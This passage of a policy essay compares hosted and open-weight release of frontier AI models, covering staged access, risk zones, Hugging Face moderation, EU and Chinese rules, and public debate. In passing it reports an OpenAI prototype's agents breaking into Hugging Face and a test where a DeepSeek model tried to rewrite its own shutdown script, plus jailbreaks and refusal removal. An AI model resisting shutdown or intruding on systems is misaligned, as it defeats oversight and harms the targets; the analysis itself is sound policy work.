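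*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic had good evidence that its existing filters were among the strongest available, since Fable 5 had withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but it apparently decided that more capable models needed better ones. This judgement is notable because Anthropic sells hosted access, although Amodei was also campaigning for AI companies to slow down. The essay was the second part of an argument he had begun in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

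Outsiders have to trust Anthropic to decide when the filters are good enough, and the company could change its mind if competitors moved ahead. The pause can still reduce public misuse while it lasts, because the public can't access the model. It protects less against accidents inside the company, where researchers may use a model long before customers do. OpenAI's prototype was still in internal use when it attacked Hugging Face.

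## What lies between hosting and open download, and who can reduce risk after release?

A developer that considers a model too risky to publish can still let other people use it. It can give access to a few trusted organisations, open a monitored service to everyone, let customers retrain the model on its servers, or send the weights only to approved recipients. The developer can reverse any of these steps except sending out the weights. After an open release, reducing risk falls mostly to the websites that distribute the model, the companies that run or modify it, and the people attackers are likely to target.

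### From vetted access to approved download

| Option | What users gain | What the provider keeps | Can the provider reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Early use, sometimes with fewer refusals or a view of the model's internals | Every hosted safeguard, and knowledge of who each user is | Yes |
| Monitored public access | Use by anyone with an account | Classifiers, monitoring, rate limits, bans and repair | Yes, apart from answers already given |
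| Hosted fine-tuning | A version adapted to their own data | Monitoring, tests of the retrained model and the power to shut it down | Yes |
| Approved download | Private and offline use, with full control of their copy | Identity checks before the download, and a contract | No |

Vetted access suits work that a provider would not let the general public do. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences. Thinking Machines compares this with responsible disclosure, where someone who finds a security flaw tells the vendor privately and allows time to fix it before telling the public. A provider can also let vetted researchers examine a model's internal workings. Researchers needed direct access to open weights to learn how shallow refusals are and that suppressing a single pattern of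 internal activity can remove them.

But the provider chooses who gets access, and it may overlook the organisations that most need help. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders only after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems.

Monitored public access lets the provider see how people try to misuse a model while the provider can still respond. It also keeps the provider's filters in place. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters on. People who ran the weights alone would lose that protection.

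Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to a download without releasing the weights. On Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines, customers bring their own data and write their own training procedure. The company argues that this provides most of the benefits of openness, but accepts that customers could do more harm this way than through a service that only answers requests. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to favour hosted fine-tuning, and some of its examples do not depend on it. For example, OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that classify content according to a written policy, from gpt-oss weights that anyone could download. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company also gains little from fine-tuning on that company's servers.

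Tse and colleagues list controlled download for approved users among the alternatives to open release. It would suit the hospital, but it works only while every recipient keeps the file private. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. Marks hidden in the weights could help a developer trace a leak, but only after it happened. Some researchers are working on encryption that would require authorisation to run a model, which might let a developer cut off a recipient. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model.

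### How a head start helps defenders

Staged release means widening access in steps, with a decision at each one. Thinking Machines describes a path that begins with a limited group of users, widens to a monitored public service and may eventually reach open weights. Defenders can use the early stages to find and fix flaws, so the value of delaying wider release depends on how quickly they install the fixes.

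Suppose that early testers find a flaw in software at 1,000 hospitals, and that each month 30% of the hospitals still exposed install the repair. Exposure here means the number of vulnerable hospitals multiplied by the time they stay vulnerable after the weights come out. If the weights come out *t* months after the repair, then:

Share of exposure avoided = 1 − 0.7ᵗ

| Head start | Hospitals still exposed at release | Exposure avoided |
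|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0% |
| Two weeks | 837 | 16% |
| Three months | 343 | 66% |
| Six months | 118 | 88% |

At this pace, the two weeks that Z.AI allowed before publishing GLM-5.3 would not help much. They would help more with software that updates itself overnight, and not at all with a medical device whose maker no longer issues fixes.

The calculation overstates the benefit of staged release in some ways. It assumes that testers find the flaw at the start and that attackers have no other way to find it. But a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was, and another developer may release an equally capable model before the waiting period ends. Thinking Machines therefore wants the stages to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful. A long delay also withholds the model from people who would have used it well.

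### What should justify the next stage?

Thinking Machines' rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, without assuming that every model will end up as a download. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify a move, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. CFG's *Beyond the binary* similarly recommends that developers open a model only on credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, but people who accept this condition can still disagree about whether a particular model meets it.

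If a monitored service rarely gives harmful answers during a hosted stage, the reason may be its safeguards, which will not accompany the weights. The requests the provider blocked are more informative, because some of them would succeed on a private copy, although monitoring probably deters users from making other harmful requests.

Before publishing the weights, a developer would want to know how dangerous the model is after someone has tried to make it more harmful, what people attempted with it while it was hosted, and how many likely targets have repaired their systems. The last is the hardest to find out and the most likely to change while release is delayed.

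A DeepSeek policy published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, so a model cleared for DeepSeek's website does not automatically qualify for download. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models available through an API. Separate approvals are an improvement on treating release as one decision, but the baseline for comparison still changes as new models come out, which critics of marginal risk object to.

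### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow feedback on their effects |
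| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, restrict access, or host the model while evaluating the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can absorb. Tse and colleagues say a model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed the fourth. They do not quantify any of these factors and ask developers for a "holistic judgment". That is understandable because the data are poor, but two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones.

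A developer's modified model might build working attacks for half of a set of known flaws, while the best existing download does so for a third. The framework does not specify whether this model is yellow. If the developer decides that it is, the permitted responses range from a brief trial with a few partners to hosting the model indefinitely.

Leaving the yellow zone is even harder, because the weights at the end of a staged release may be identical to those at the start, and users can still remove the refusals. Publication becomes acceptable only if something else has changed, such as the state of hospitals' software or the availability of equivalent models. Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of structured access and say that the developer released the weights once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Those steps concern the developer's readiness and do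 not establish that the people exposed to attacks had become any safer.

Read strictly, the yellow zone does give a usable rule. The green zone requires acceptable risk even from maliciously modified copies, so a developer should not publish weights to everyone while its model is still in the yellow zone. To know when the model has moved to the green zone, the developer would have to write down a test in advance. The test might require, for instance, that 90% of a sample of likely targets have installed the relevant repairs, which would take about six and a half months in the hospital example. A developer could dispute the 90% threshold, but outsiders could at least see whether it had kept to its own rule.

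A model can also turn red after publication, for example if someone finds a much better way to fine-tune it. The developer can then only ask others to respond.

### Who can act after a download?

Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift to distribution platforms and to the companies that deploy a model. These platforms and companies have different powers, and none can replace the control a developer has over a hosted model.

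A company that runs the model for others can rebuild most of the hosted safeguards. It can also decline to serve copies that someone has modified to remove the model's refusals. This matters most for the largest models, since many people who want such a copy can't afford the hardware to run it.

People who modify a model can test it again, name the model they started from and pass on its restrictions, but those who modify it to cause harm will do none of this. Software can sometimes infer which model a modified version came from. Tse and colleagues think such methods make anonymous misuse harder, even though people can defeat them with some effort.

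Deployers, such as a bank that builds a model into its customer service, decide which records and tools the model can reach. A mistaken answer does less damage when the model can't move money. Deployers have a direct interest in choosing this access well, unlike someone who publishes a modified version of a model and never sees what happens to it.

Defenders of likely targets can reduce harm without knowing which model an attacker used. For example, a laboratory that makes DNA to order can check each sequence before shipping it, which would obstruct someone who got instructions from a downloadable model, a hosted one or a textbook. Such defences remain useful after a model has spread beyond anyone's control, but the organisations that pay for them had no say in the release.

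### Hugging Face's policy and its enforcement

A hosting platform is the most obvious place to stop a dangerous derivative, because deleting the file prevents anyone else from downloading it from that platform. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, and it can act immediately on clear violations. It also moderates machine-learning content case by case, under a clause that ConductAtlas criticises for giving no criteria, process or notice requirements.

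The word "designed" matters a great deal because a model with its refusals removed will help a security tester or a novelist as well as an attacker. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, told Transformer that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". A platform that accepts this defence needs other evidence of the publisher's purpose, and the easiest to find is the model's description.

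Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, shows that the platform removes risky models unevenly. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyber use. In November, the account that had posted it still offered another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests by that account's tests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different account's version was described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its creators claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware and keyloggers, programs that record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

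If a model is judged by its description, a publisher can keep it online by rewording the description. The ransomware example suggests that even an incriminating description doesn't reliably lead to removal. The rules are vague, but enforcement is also weak in clearer cases. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found add-ons for a pornographic image model that imitated senior American politicians, in breach of the site's ban on sexual content made without consent. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of the site's nine top image tools would undress a woman when plainly asked. In a larger group of tools, only 3% had any moderation.

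Better enforcement on one site wouldn't stop people from uploading the same models to another. Users moved thousands of deleted image models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media. Payment companies evidently have some power over a platform, but in this case their pressure mostly moved the models to another site. If platforms shared a list of deleted files, each could block exact copies automatically. But compressing or slightly retraining a model changes the file, so the list would mostly stop people who did neither.

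### What the rules require as of December 2026

EU rules relax some duties for open models, but not for those that pose systemic risk, the EU's category for highly capable models whose harms could spread widely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that companies that sign the code commit to keeping documentation for every general-purpose model they distribute in the EU, except free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. For open models that do pose systemic risk, Tse and colleagues list duties to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity.

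Publishing the weights affects each of these duties differently. A developer can evaluate and attack its own model before release as well as a hosted provider can. Tracking incidents will depend on victims, researchers and operators reporting them. Cybersecurity to prevent theft of the weights loses most of its purpose once they are public.

According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the rules, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hospital that adapts a model to its own medical notes would probably not meet that threshold. Removing refusals is harder to classify, because it adds no knowledge to the model but makes the model's existing knowledge available to anyone. If regulators treated that as a significant change in risk, many anonymous hobbyists would take on provider duties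 that would be hard to enforce.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is old enough to qualify for that deadline.

China has addressed open models more directly, though in guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued by the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, under the direction of its internet regulator, criticizes both open and closed release. People can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. A closed model's safeguards follow opaque rules that its maker alone sets, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Few official documents discuss both problems together, and the second is easy to forget when discussing misuse.

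TC260 would grade risks by how capable an AI system is, how widely people use it and in what setting. The developer of a downloadable model may know only how capable it is, so deployers would have to supply much of the assessment. The committee also separates the responsibilities of developers, service providers and users. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the Chinese broadcaster 央广网, adds that companies should build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. With a downloadable model, however, a company can withdraw only its own support.

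In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can measure companies against the framework, even though it is not compulsory. The interviewer notes that it also lists prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. Chinese courts may give such guidance more weight. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault, with a higher duty of care for more autonomous systems. A developer that published weights after ignoring its own test results would presumably be easier to find at fault than one that followed the framework.

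Stricter Chinese rules are possible. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing official concern in a standards roadmap about the abuse of open-source models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may regulate open models in tiers. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a clampdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and Chinese companies have kept publishing weights.

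The U.S. federal government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 could stop the developer of a downloadable model from uploading it again, but it would not affect copies elsewhere.

Transformer reported in June 2026 that sharing sexual images made without consent was illegal in the United States and that creating them was illegal in certain states, but that no law explicitly banned distributing the AI tools used to make them. Britain had passed a ban on distributing such tools, but it was not yet in force. A ban like this would give platforms a legal reason to delete the tools before anyone used them, though it would be harder to write one for a general model that can produce both illegal and legal images.

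## Is residual risk always higher for a downloadable model than for a hosted system?

A downloadable model can carry less risk than a hosted one because it is less capable. In 2025, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model failed every simulated network attack it attempted without hints. In 2026, a prototype that OpenAI kept on its own servers broke into Hugging Face. It is harder to say whether publishing the weights of a given model always leaves more risk than hosting that model. The answer depends partly on how hosts, attackers and defenders behave, and partly on how one defines a model's risk.

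### The argument from available safeguards

A developer that publishes weights can filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and write good documentation. A host can do all of this too, and it can also run classifiers, monitor accounts, ban users and withdraw the model. Whatever level of risk the publisher achieves, the host could match it by making the same choices, and it may be able to do better. If D is the set of safeguards a developer can use with a download, H is the set it can use with hosting, and H contains everything in D, then:

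Lowest possible risk with H ≤ lowest possible risk with D

Suppose, using invented figures, that refusal training reduces a model's risk from 10 to 7, and that classifiers and monitoring reduce it to 2. A host can choose any of these levels, but the publisher of a downloadable model can't get below 7. Casper and colleagues support the premise that a host has more safeguards available.

The argument holds even if hosted safeguards work poorly. If attackers got past every classifier and every ban, the host's residual risk would equal the publisher's. Safeguards can also do harm, as when refusals hindered Hugging Face's investigators. But a host that finds a safeguard doing more harm than good can switch it off, either for everyone or for customers it trusts.

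But the argument is about the lowest risk a host could reach, and a host may not try to reach it. It also assumes that publishing the weights has no protective effects that a host couldn't reproduce.

### Hosts that don't use their safeguards

Companies that host models often have much weaker safeguards than they could. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, exploited weaknesses that other companies already defended against. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. He edited his CV on the hacked machine he was attacking from, which gave investigators his full name. If hosted safeguards didn't stop someone this careless, they probably also fail to stop many people who are more careful.

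A company can also change its own checks without outsiders knowing the effect. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave its work to other teams. In August, OpenAI's president admitted that the company had underestimated its models' hacking ability. The article accepts that the order of events doesn't prove a connection, and the new arrangement might work just as well. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, because OpenAI hasn't said who now approves the assessments.

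People can misuse a hosted model with no working safeguards about as freely as a downloadable one, but the lack of safeguards alone doesn't make the downloadable version safer. For that, the people who run the downloaded model would have to guard it better than the developer would have, or openness would have to prevent some harm. A careless host can also improve its safeguards later, whereas a developer can't take back weights it has published.

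### What a host cannot copy

Openness has some protective effects that hosting lacks. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with how the model behaves, and that testers can attack it with the same tools criminals would use. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most capable of its time.

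Openness about safeguards may have a similar effect. When OpenAI published some of its safety classifiers, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune (2025) that sharing how defences work might cause "short-term pain" but would lead to defences that are hard to bypass.

The argument for outside scrutiny is strongest when someone can fix the flaws that outsiders find, but a fix to a downloadable model reaches only the people who install it. Bengio and colleagues add that scrutiny may not uncover a harmful flaw, and that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A host could get some of the benefit of outside scrutiny by giving vetted researchers access to the weights, though it might not choose its harshest critics.

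The benefits of running a model locally for defence are harder for a host to match. A company may hold logs full of stolen passwords that it can't safely send to anyone else, and changing what a hosted model refuses wouldn't solve that problem. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe gives several reasons to think that wide access helps defenders most. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before they release it. They also have more to gain, since skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation with older methods.

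Saxe also expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on hosted models, where a provider can watch and block them. The hacker with the CV and the spies and criminals whom Anthropic has caught using Claude are counterexamples. These cases show that some attackers accept the risk of surveillance, so monitoring hosted models remains useful. They don't show which kind of model attackers prefer, because hosted misuse is much easier to detect.

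Tse and colleagues argue that open release can strengthen a society's defences, but lowers overall risk only if those defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain new abilities. A large bank with its own security team might improve its defences that quickly, but a small hospital that waits months for its supplier to patch a scanner probably wouldn't.

### What does "the risk of a model" mean?

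A model causes harm only as part of a system, because weights do nothing on their own. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) applies this idea from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than of its parts. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts that tradition with most work on advanced AI. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, which the paper calls downstream safety. AI researchers more often study upstream safety, such as whether a model can explain how to make a bomb, whatever its eventual use.

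Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about misuse can't be answered by looking at the model alone. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should click on a link. It is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They would therefore put most defences outside the model, such as in email scanners, and they suspect that the difference in safety between open and closed release may then be small.

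They make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as images of child sexual abuse, and they accept that monitoring is a potential advantage of closed models. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. For example, leaving virology out of the training data changes every system that people build from the model.

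Since one model can become many systems, there are at least two ways to define its risk:

Worst-case risk = the largest Rⱼ among the systems that someone could build

Expected risk = Σ qⱼ × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the expected harm from system *j* if it exists, and qⱼ is the chance that somebody builds it. The two definitions can rank the same pair of options differently. As an example with invented figures, suppose people could build three systems from a downloadable model.

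| System | Harm if it exists | Chance that someone builds it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's guarded assistant | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| An unfiltered chatbot | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| A criminal group's hacking agent | 200 | 1% | 2 |

Publishing the weights has a worst-case harm of 200 and an expected harm of 5. If the developer instead kept the weights and offered the model only through a popular, badly guarded app, the expected harm would be 8. Publishing would then be 25 times as risky as hosting in the worst case, but less risky by expected harm. The second comparison depends on the chance that someone builds the hacking agent, which nobody can measure well after a release. If that chance were 5% instead of 1%, the expected harm of publishing would be 13, and hosting would be safer by both measures.

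Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to estimate the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, but say a proprietary model can be assessed as its provider intends to run it. If both use the same weights, the hosted system is one of the systems that someone could build from the download, so by definition the download's worst case can't be lower.

The convention is still sensible for deciding on an irreversible release, particularly if the worst system could kill many people. It is less fair as a comparison, because hosted models also have worst cases, including theft of the weights. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that an assessment of OpenAI's public products would not have covered.

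Some writers consider the focus on weights a distraction. EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026) proposes that risk increases with a system's reasoning ability, tools, authority, connections, persistence and scale, and decreases with containment, monitoring and enforcement. The blogger developed this formula in a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody has tested it, but it is a reasonable list of what matters. On this view, openness has little to do with how well a system is designed. But openness does determine who can design one, and a criminal who runs a private copy controls every factor on the list.

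### How a substitute narrows the gap

Expected harm also depends on what people would do without the download. Take another invented example, in which people attempt some kind of misuse. An attempt succeeds 90% of the time with the downloadable version of a model and 5% of the time with the hosted version, a difference of 85 percentage points. But those who fail can turn to an existing substitute, perhaps an older downloadable model or a badly guarded hosted one. Suppose the substitute works for 85% of them. Then:

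Success if the model is downloadable = 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 98.5%

Success if the model is only hosted = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.85 = 85.75%

The difference is now about 13 points instead of 85. More generally, if *a* is the success rate with the download, *b* the rate with hosting and *s* the rate with the substitute:

Gap = (a − b) × (1 − s)

In this case the gap is (0.90 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.85). Publication makes less difference when the substitute is better, which is the reasoning behind marginal risk. The gap disappears only if the substitute always works or if the hosted version is as easy to misuse as the download.

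The result depends on how many people try the substitute. If half of those who fail with the hosted model give up, the substitute works for only 42.5% of those who fail, and the gap grows to about 49 points. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the threat of losing an account or facing prosecution might deter some people. Anyone deterred from trying the hosted model at all would widen the gap further, because the calculation counts only people who make an attempt.

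*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), from the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, level with the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. That lag doesn't translate directly into a success rate for someone using a substitute. For writing a persuasive scam email, a substitute half a year behind may work as well as a new model, which would put *s* close to 1. For breaking into well-defended software, it might almost never succeed. A developer could therefore find a small gap for fraud and a large one for advanced hacking when publishing the same file.

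### When defenders could reverse the order

In this calculation, publishing can never reduce the number of successful attacks as long as the download is easier to misuse than the hosted version. Adding a benefit to defenders changes that. Suppose that a downloadable model lets defenders prevent a share *d* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and that hosting gives them no such help. Publication then leads to fewer successful attacks if:

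0.985 × (1 − d) < 0.8575

This is true when *d* is more than about 13%. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the quality of the substitute, if everything else in the example stays the same.

| How often the substitute works | Success with the download | Success with hosting only | Gap in points | Share defenders must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no substitute) | 90% | 5% | 85 | 94% |
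| 50% | 95% | 52.5% | 42.5 | 45% |
| 85% | 98.5% | 85.8% | 12.8 | 13% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 4.3 | 4% |

The case for publishing is therefore weakest for a model that gives people a dangerous new ability, and strongest for one that attackers can easily replace. But a good substitute may also reduce the benefit to defenders, because they can use it too and only the extra protection from the new model counts.

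Hosting can also help defenders. If a programme for trusted organisations would prevent 10% of successful attacks without publishing the model, a downloadable version would have to prevent about 22% to leave less residual risk. Narayanan and Kapoor report that security professionals generally think it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. Vetted access is a third option that gives defenders the tools while keeping them from most attackers. It works only if the programme includes the defenders who need help and attackers have no good substitute.

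Nobody has measured *d*, and it probably varies a lot between hazards. Defenders may be able to fix a flaw in their own software within days of finding it, but a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop and distribute. Defenders gain almost nothing from a model that can produce sexual images of people without their consent. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software flaws but substantial for such images.

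Their judgement about software is now out of date. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites an Epoch AI experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Defenders can use the same ability to find such flaws first, so the experiment shows that both sides have gained, but not which has gained more.

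A developer that publishes a general model releases its harmful uses in biology along with its benefits for software security, unless it kept the relevant biological knowledge out of the weights. A comparison of publishing and hosting therefore has to consider all hazards together, weighted by severity. A large reduction in ordinary hacking might not make up for even a small increase in the chance of a pandemic.

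### Anthropic and Greg Brockman on the risks of open release

The public argument over open-weight models intensified in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3's debut prompted Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies to sign a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition.

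In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. Amodei's main worry was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they published them. The second worry was misuse, and Amodei wrote that open-weight models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models" because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published.

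To address misuse, Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and using the results to determine whether openness adds risk. Amodei disagreed with the letter that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Amodei gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

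This position doesn't claim that a downloadable model is always riskier. One good objection to it is that applying the same tests to both kinds of model can still affect their developers unequally. If a hosted model fails, its provider can add a classifier and try again, but the developer of a downloadable model may have no fix that users can't remove. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers Anthropic's security concerns credible, but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to treating safeguards in the model as a complete solution. Banks can also block suspicious payments, for example, and fertiliser sellers can control the ingredients of explosives.

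Testers can measure before release how often a modified model builds a working attack, but it is much harder to measure in advance how many attacks thousands of defenders would prevent with the same model. Regulators who relied only on such tests would tend to count the harms of openness more fully than its benefits. That bias would matter less in biology, where Amodei expects the benefits to defenders to come late.

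The following month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific case in *The Defender's Window*. He explained that OpenAI had released its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers, but that companies had since published models only a few months behind. He expected the next one to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3. He still thought that AI could favour defenders in the long run if they moved quickly. As a demonstration, he asked ChatGPT to check a personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in roughly an hour.

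The demonstration supports hosted defence because it used a publicly available hosted model. But it involved a simple website with few secrets, and the owner wasn't under attack at the time. Brockman advises organisations to apply for trusted access before they need it, but those that don't know about the programme or don't qualify would get less from the head start. Brockman also conceded that the Hugging Face breach showed OpenAI had underestimated its own models, which is a reason to doubt any argument that relies on the host's judgement.

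Brockman does not oppose open weights in general. OpenAI publishes some models, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined the letter the weekend after it was published. The National (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcoming the letter and saying he wants the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosts and users to secure the systems they control. That requirement could apply to a company running a downloaded model, but criminals would ignore it.

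Lambert, who has defended open models, agrees with part of Brockman's forecast. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert argued that even an accidental open release of Claude Mythos would have been more or less fine, while expecting a clear increase in security incidents, "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". After a surge of serious software flaws in October, Lambert largely stood by this, but nervously, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word. Lambert disagrees with those who predicted disaster mostly about how much harm a release would add, and less about whether it would add any.

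### Jensen Huang, Clément Delangue and Andrew Ng on the benefits

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft, accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and modified versions are difficult to trace. But its signatories argue that closed models are "not inherently safe", since they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that depending on a few of them would create single points of failure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. According to The State of AI, he wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

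This argument rebuts the assumption that hosting makes a model safe, but it doesn't show that hosting a model leaves as much risk as publishing it. The letter's point about dependence is stronger, because a failure at one large provider could affect many customers at once, and adding safeguards to the provider's model wouldn't remove their dependence on it.

The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, which has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. This comparison is much weaker for misuse than for flaws that hurt a model's own users, such as a weakness to hidden instructions in emails. Most users of open-source software want a flaw repaired because it endangers them, but if a model's flaw is that it helps with fraud, the people committing fraud want to keep it.

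Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched an alliance of companies to develop open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that safety depends on the whole system around an agent, including its permissions, guardrails and logs, and that the risks of misuse "do not disappear in closed systems". An organisation defending itself can build all of these protections around a downloaded model, and sharing open tools would make that easier, but an attacker can leave them out. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the spread of those models, much as Anthropic has in selling hosted access.

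Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, emphasises the independence that open models give defenders, who can use them without asking anyone's permission. The best reply is that defenders can get permission before an emergency, through programmes like the one Hugging Face later joined. But this helps well-known companies more than small ones, and the provider can still withdraw permission. Attackers can also use open models without permission, so independence alone doesn't show which side benefits more.

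In *when guardrails go wrong*, Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues for putting more effort into responsible use than into making models "safe", because whether a tool like a hammer helps or harms depends mainly on how people use it. Ng still accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as detailed directions for hurting someone. Ng also argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and so makes it safer, and that some companies exaggerate the dangers of open models to win favourable regulation.

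The emphasis on responsible use can also be an argument for hosting, because a host can notice that a customer is attacking a hospital and close the account. Nobody can do that for a private copy. Ng could answer that the law holds people responsible for what they do with a hammer, although nobody monitors hammers. Legal responsibility works if the police can identify the attacker and the damage is limited. It gives less protection against a foreign spy agency, or against an attack so severe that punishing someone afterwards does little to make up for it.

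Some supporters of open models acknowledge both their benefits and their risks. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) opposes an outright US ban on foreign open-weight models because they are cheap, private and useful for security work that American companies' guardrails block. Uren also expects people to strip the safeguards from increasingly capable models and misuse them, and suspects that governments will soon stop the current open-weight releases.

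### The position of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*

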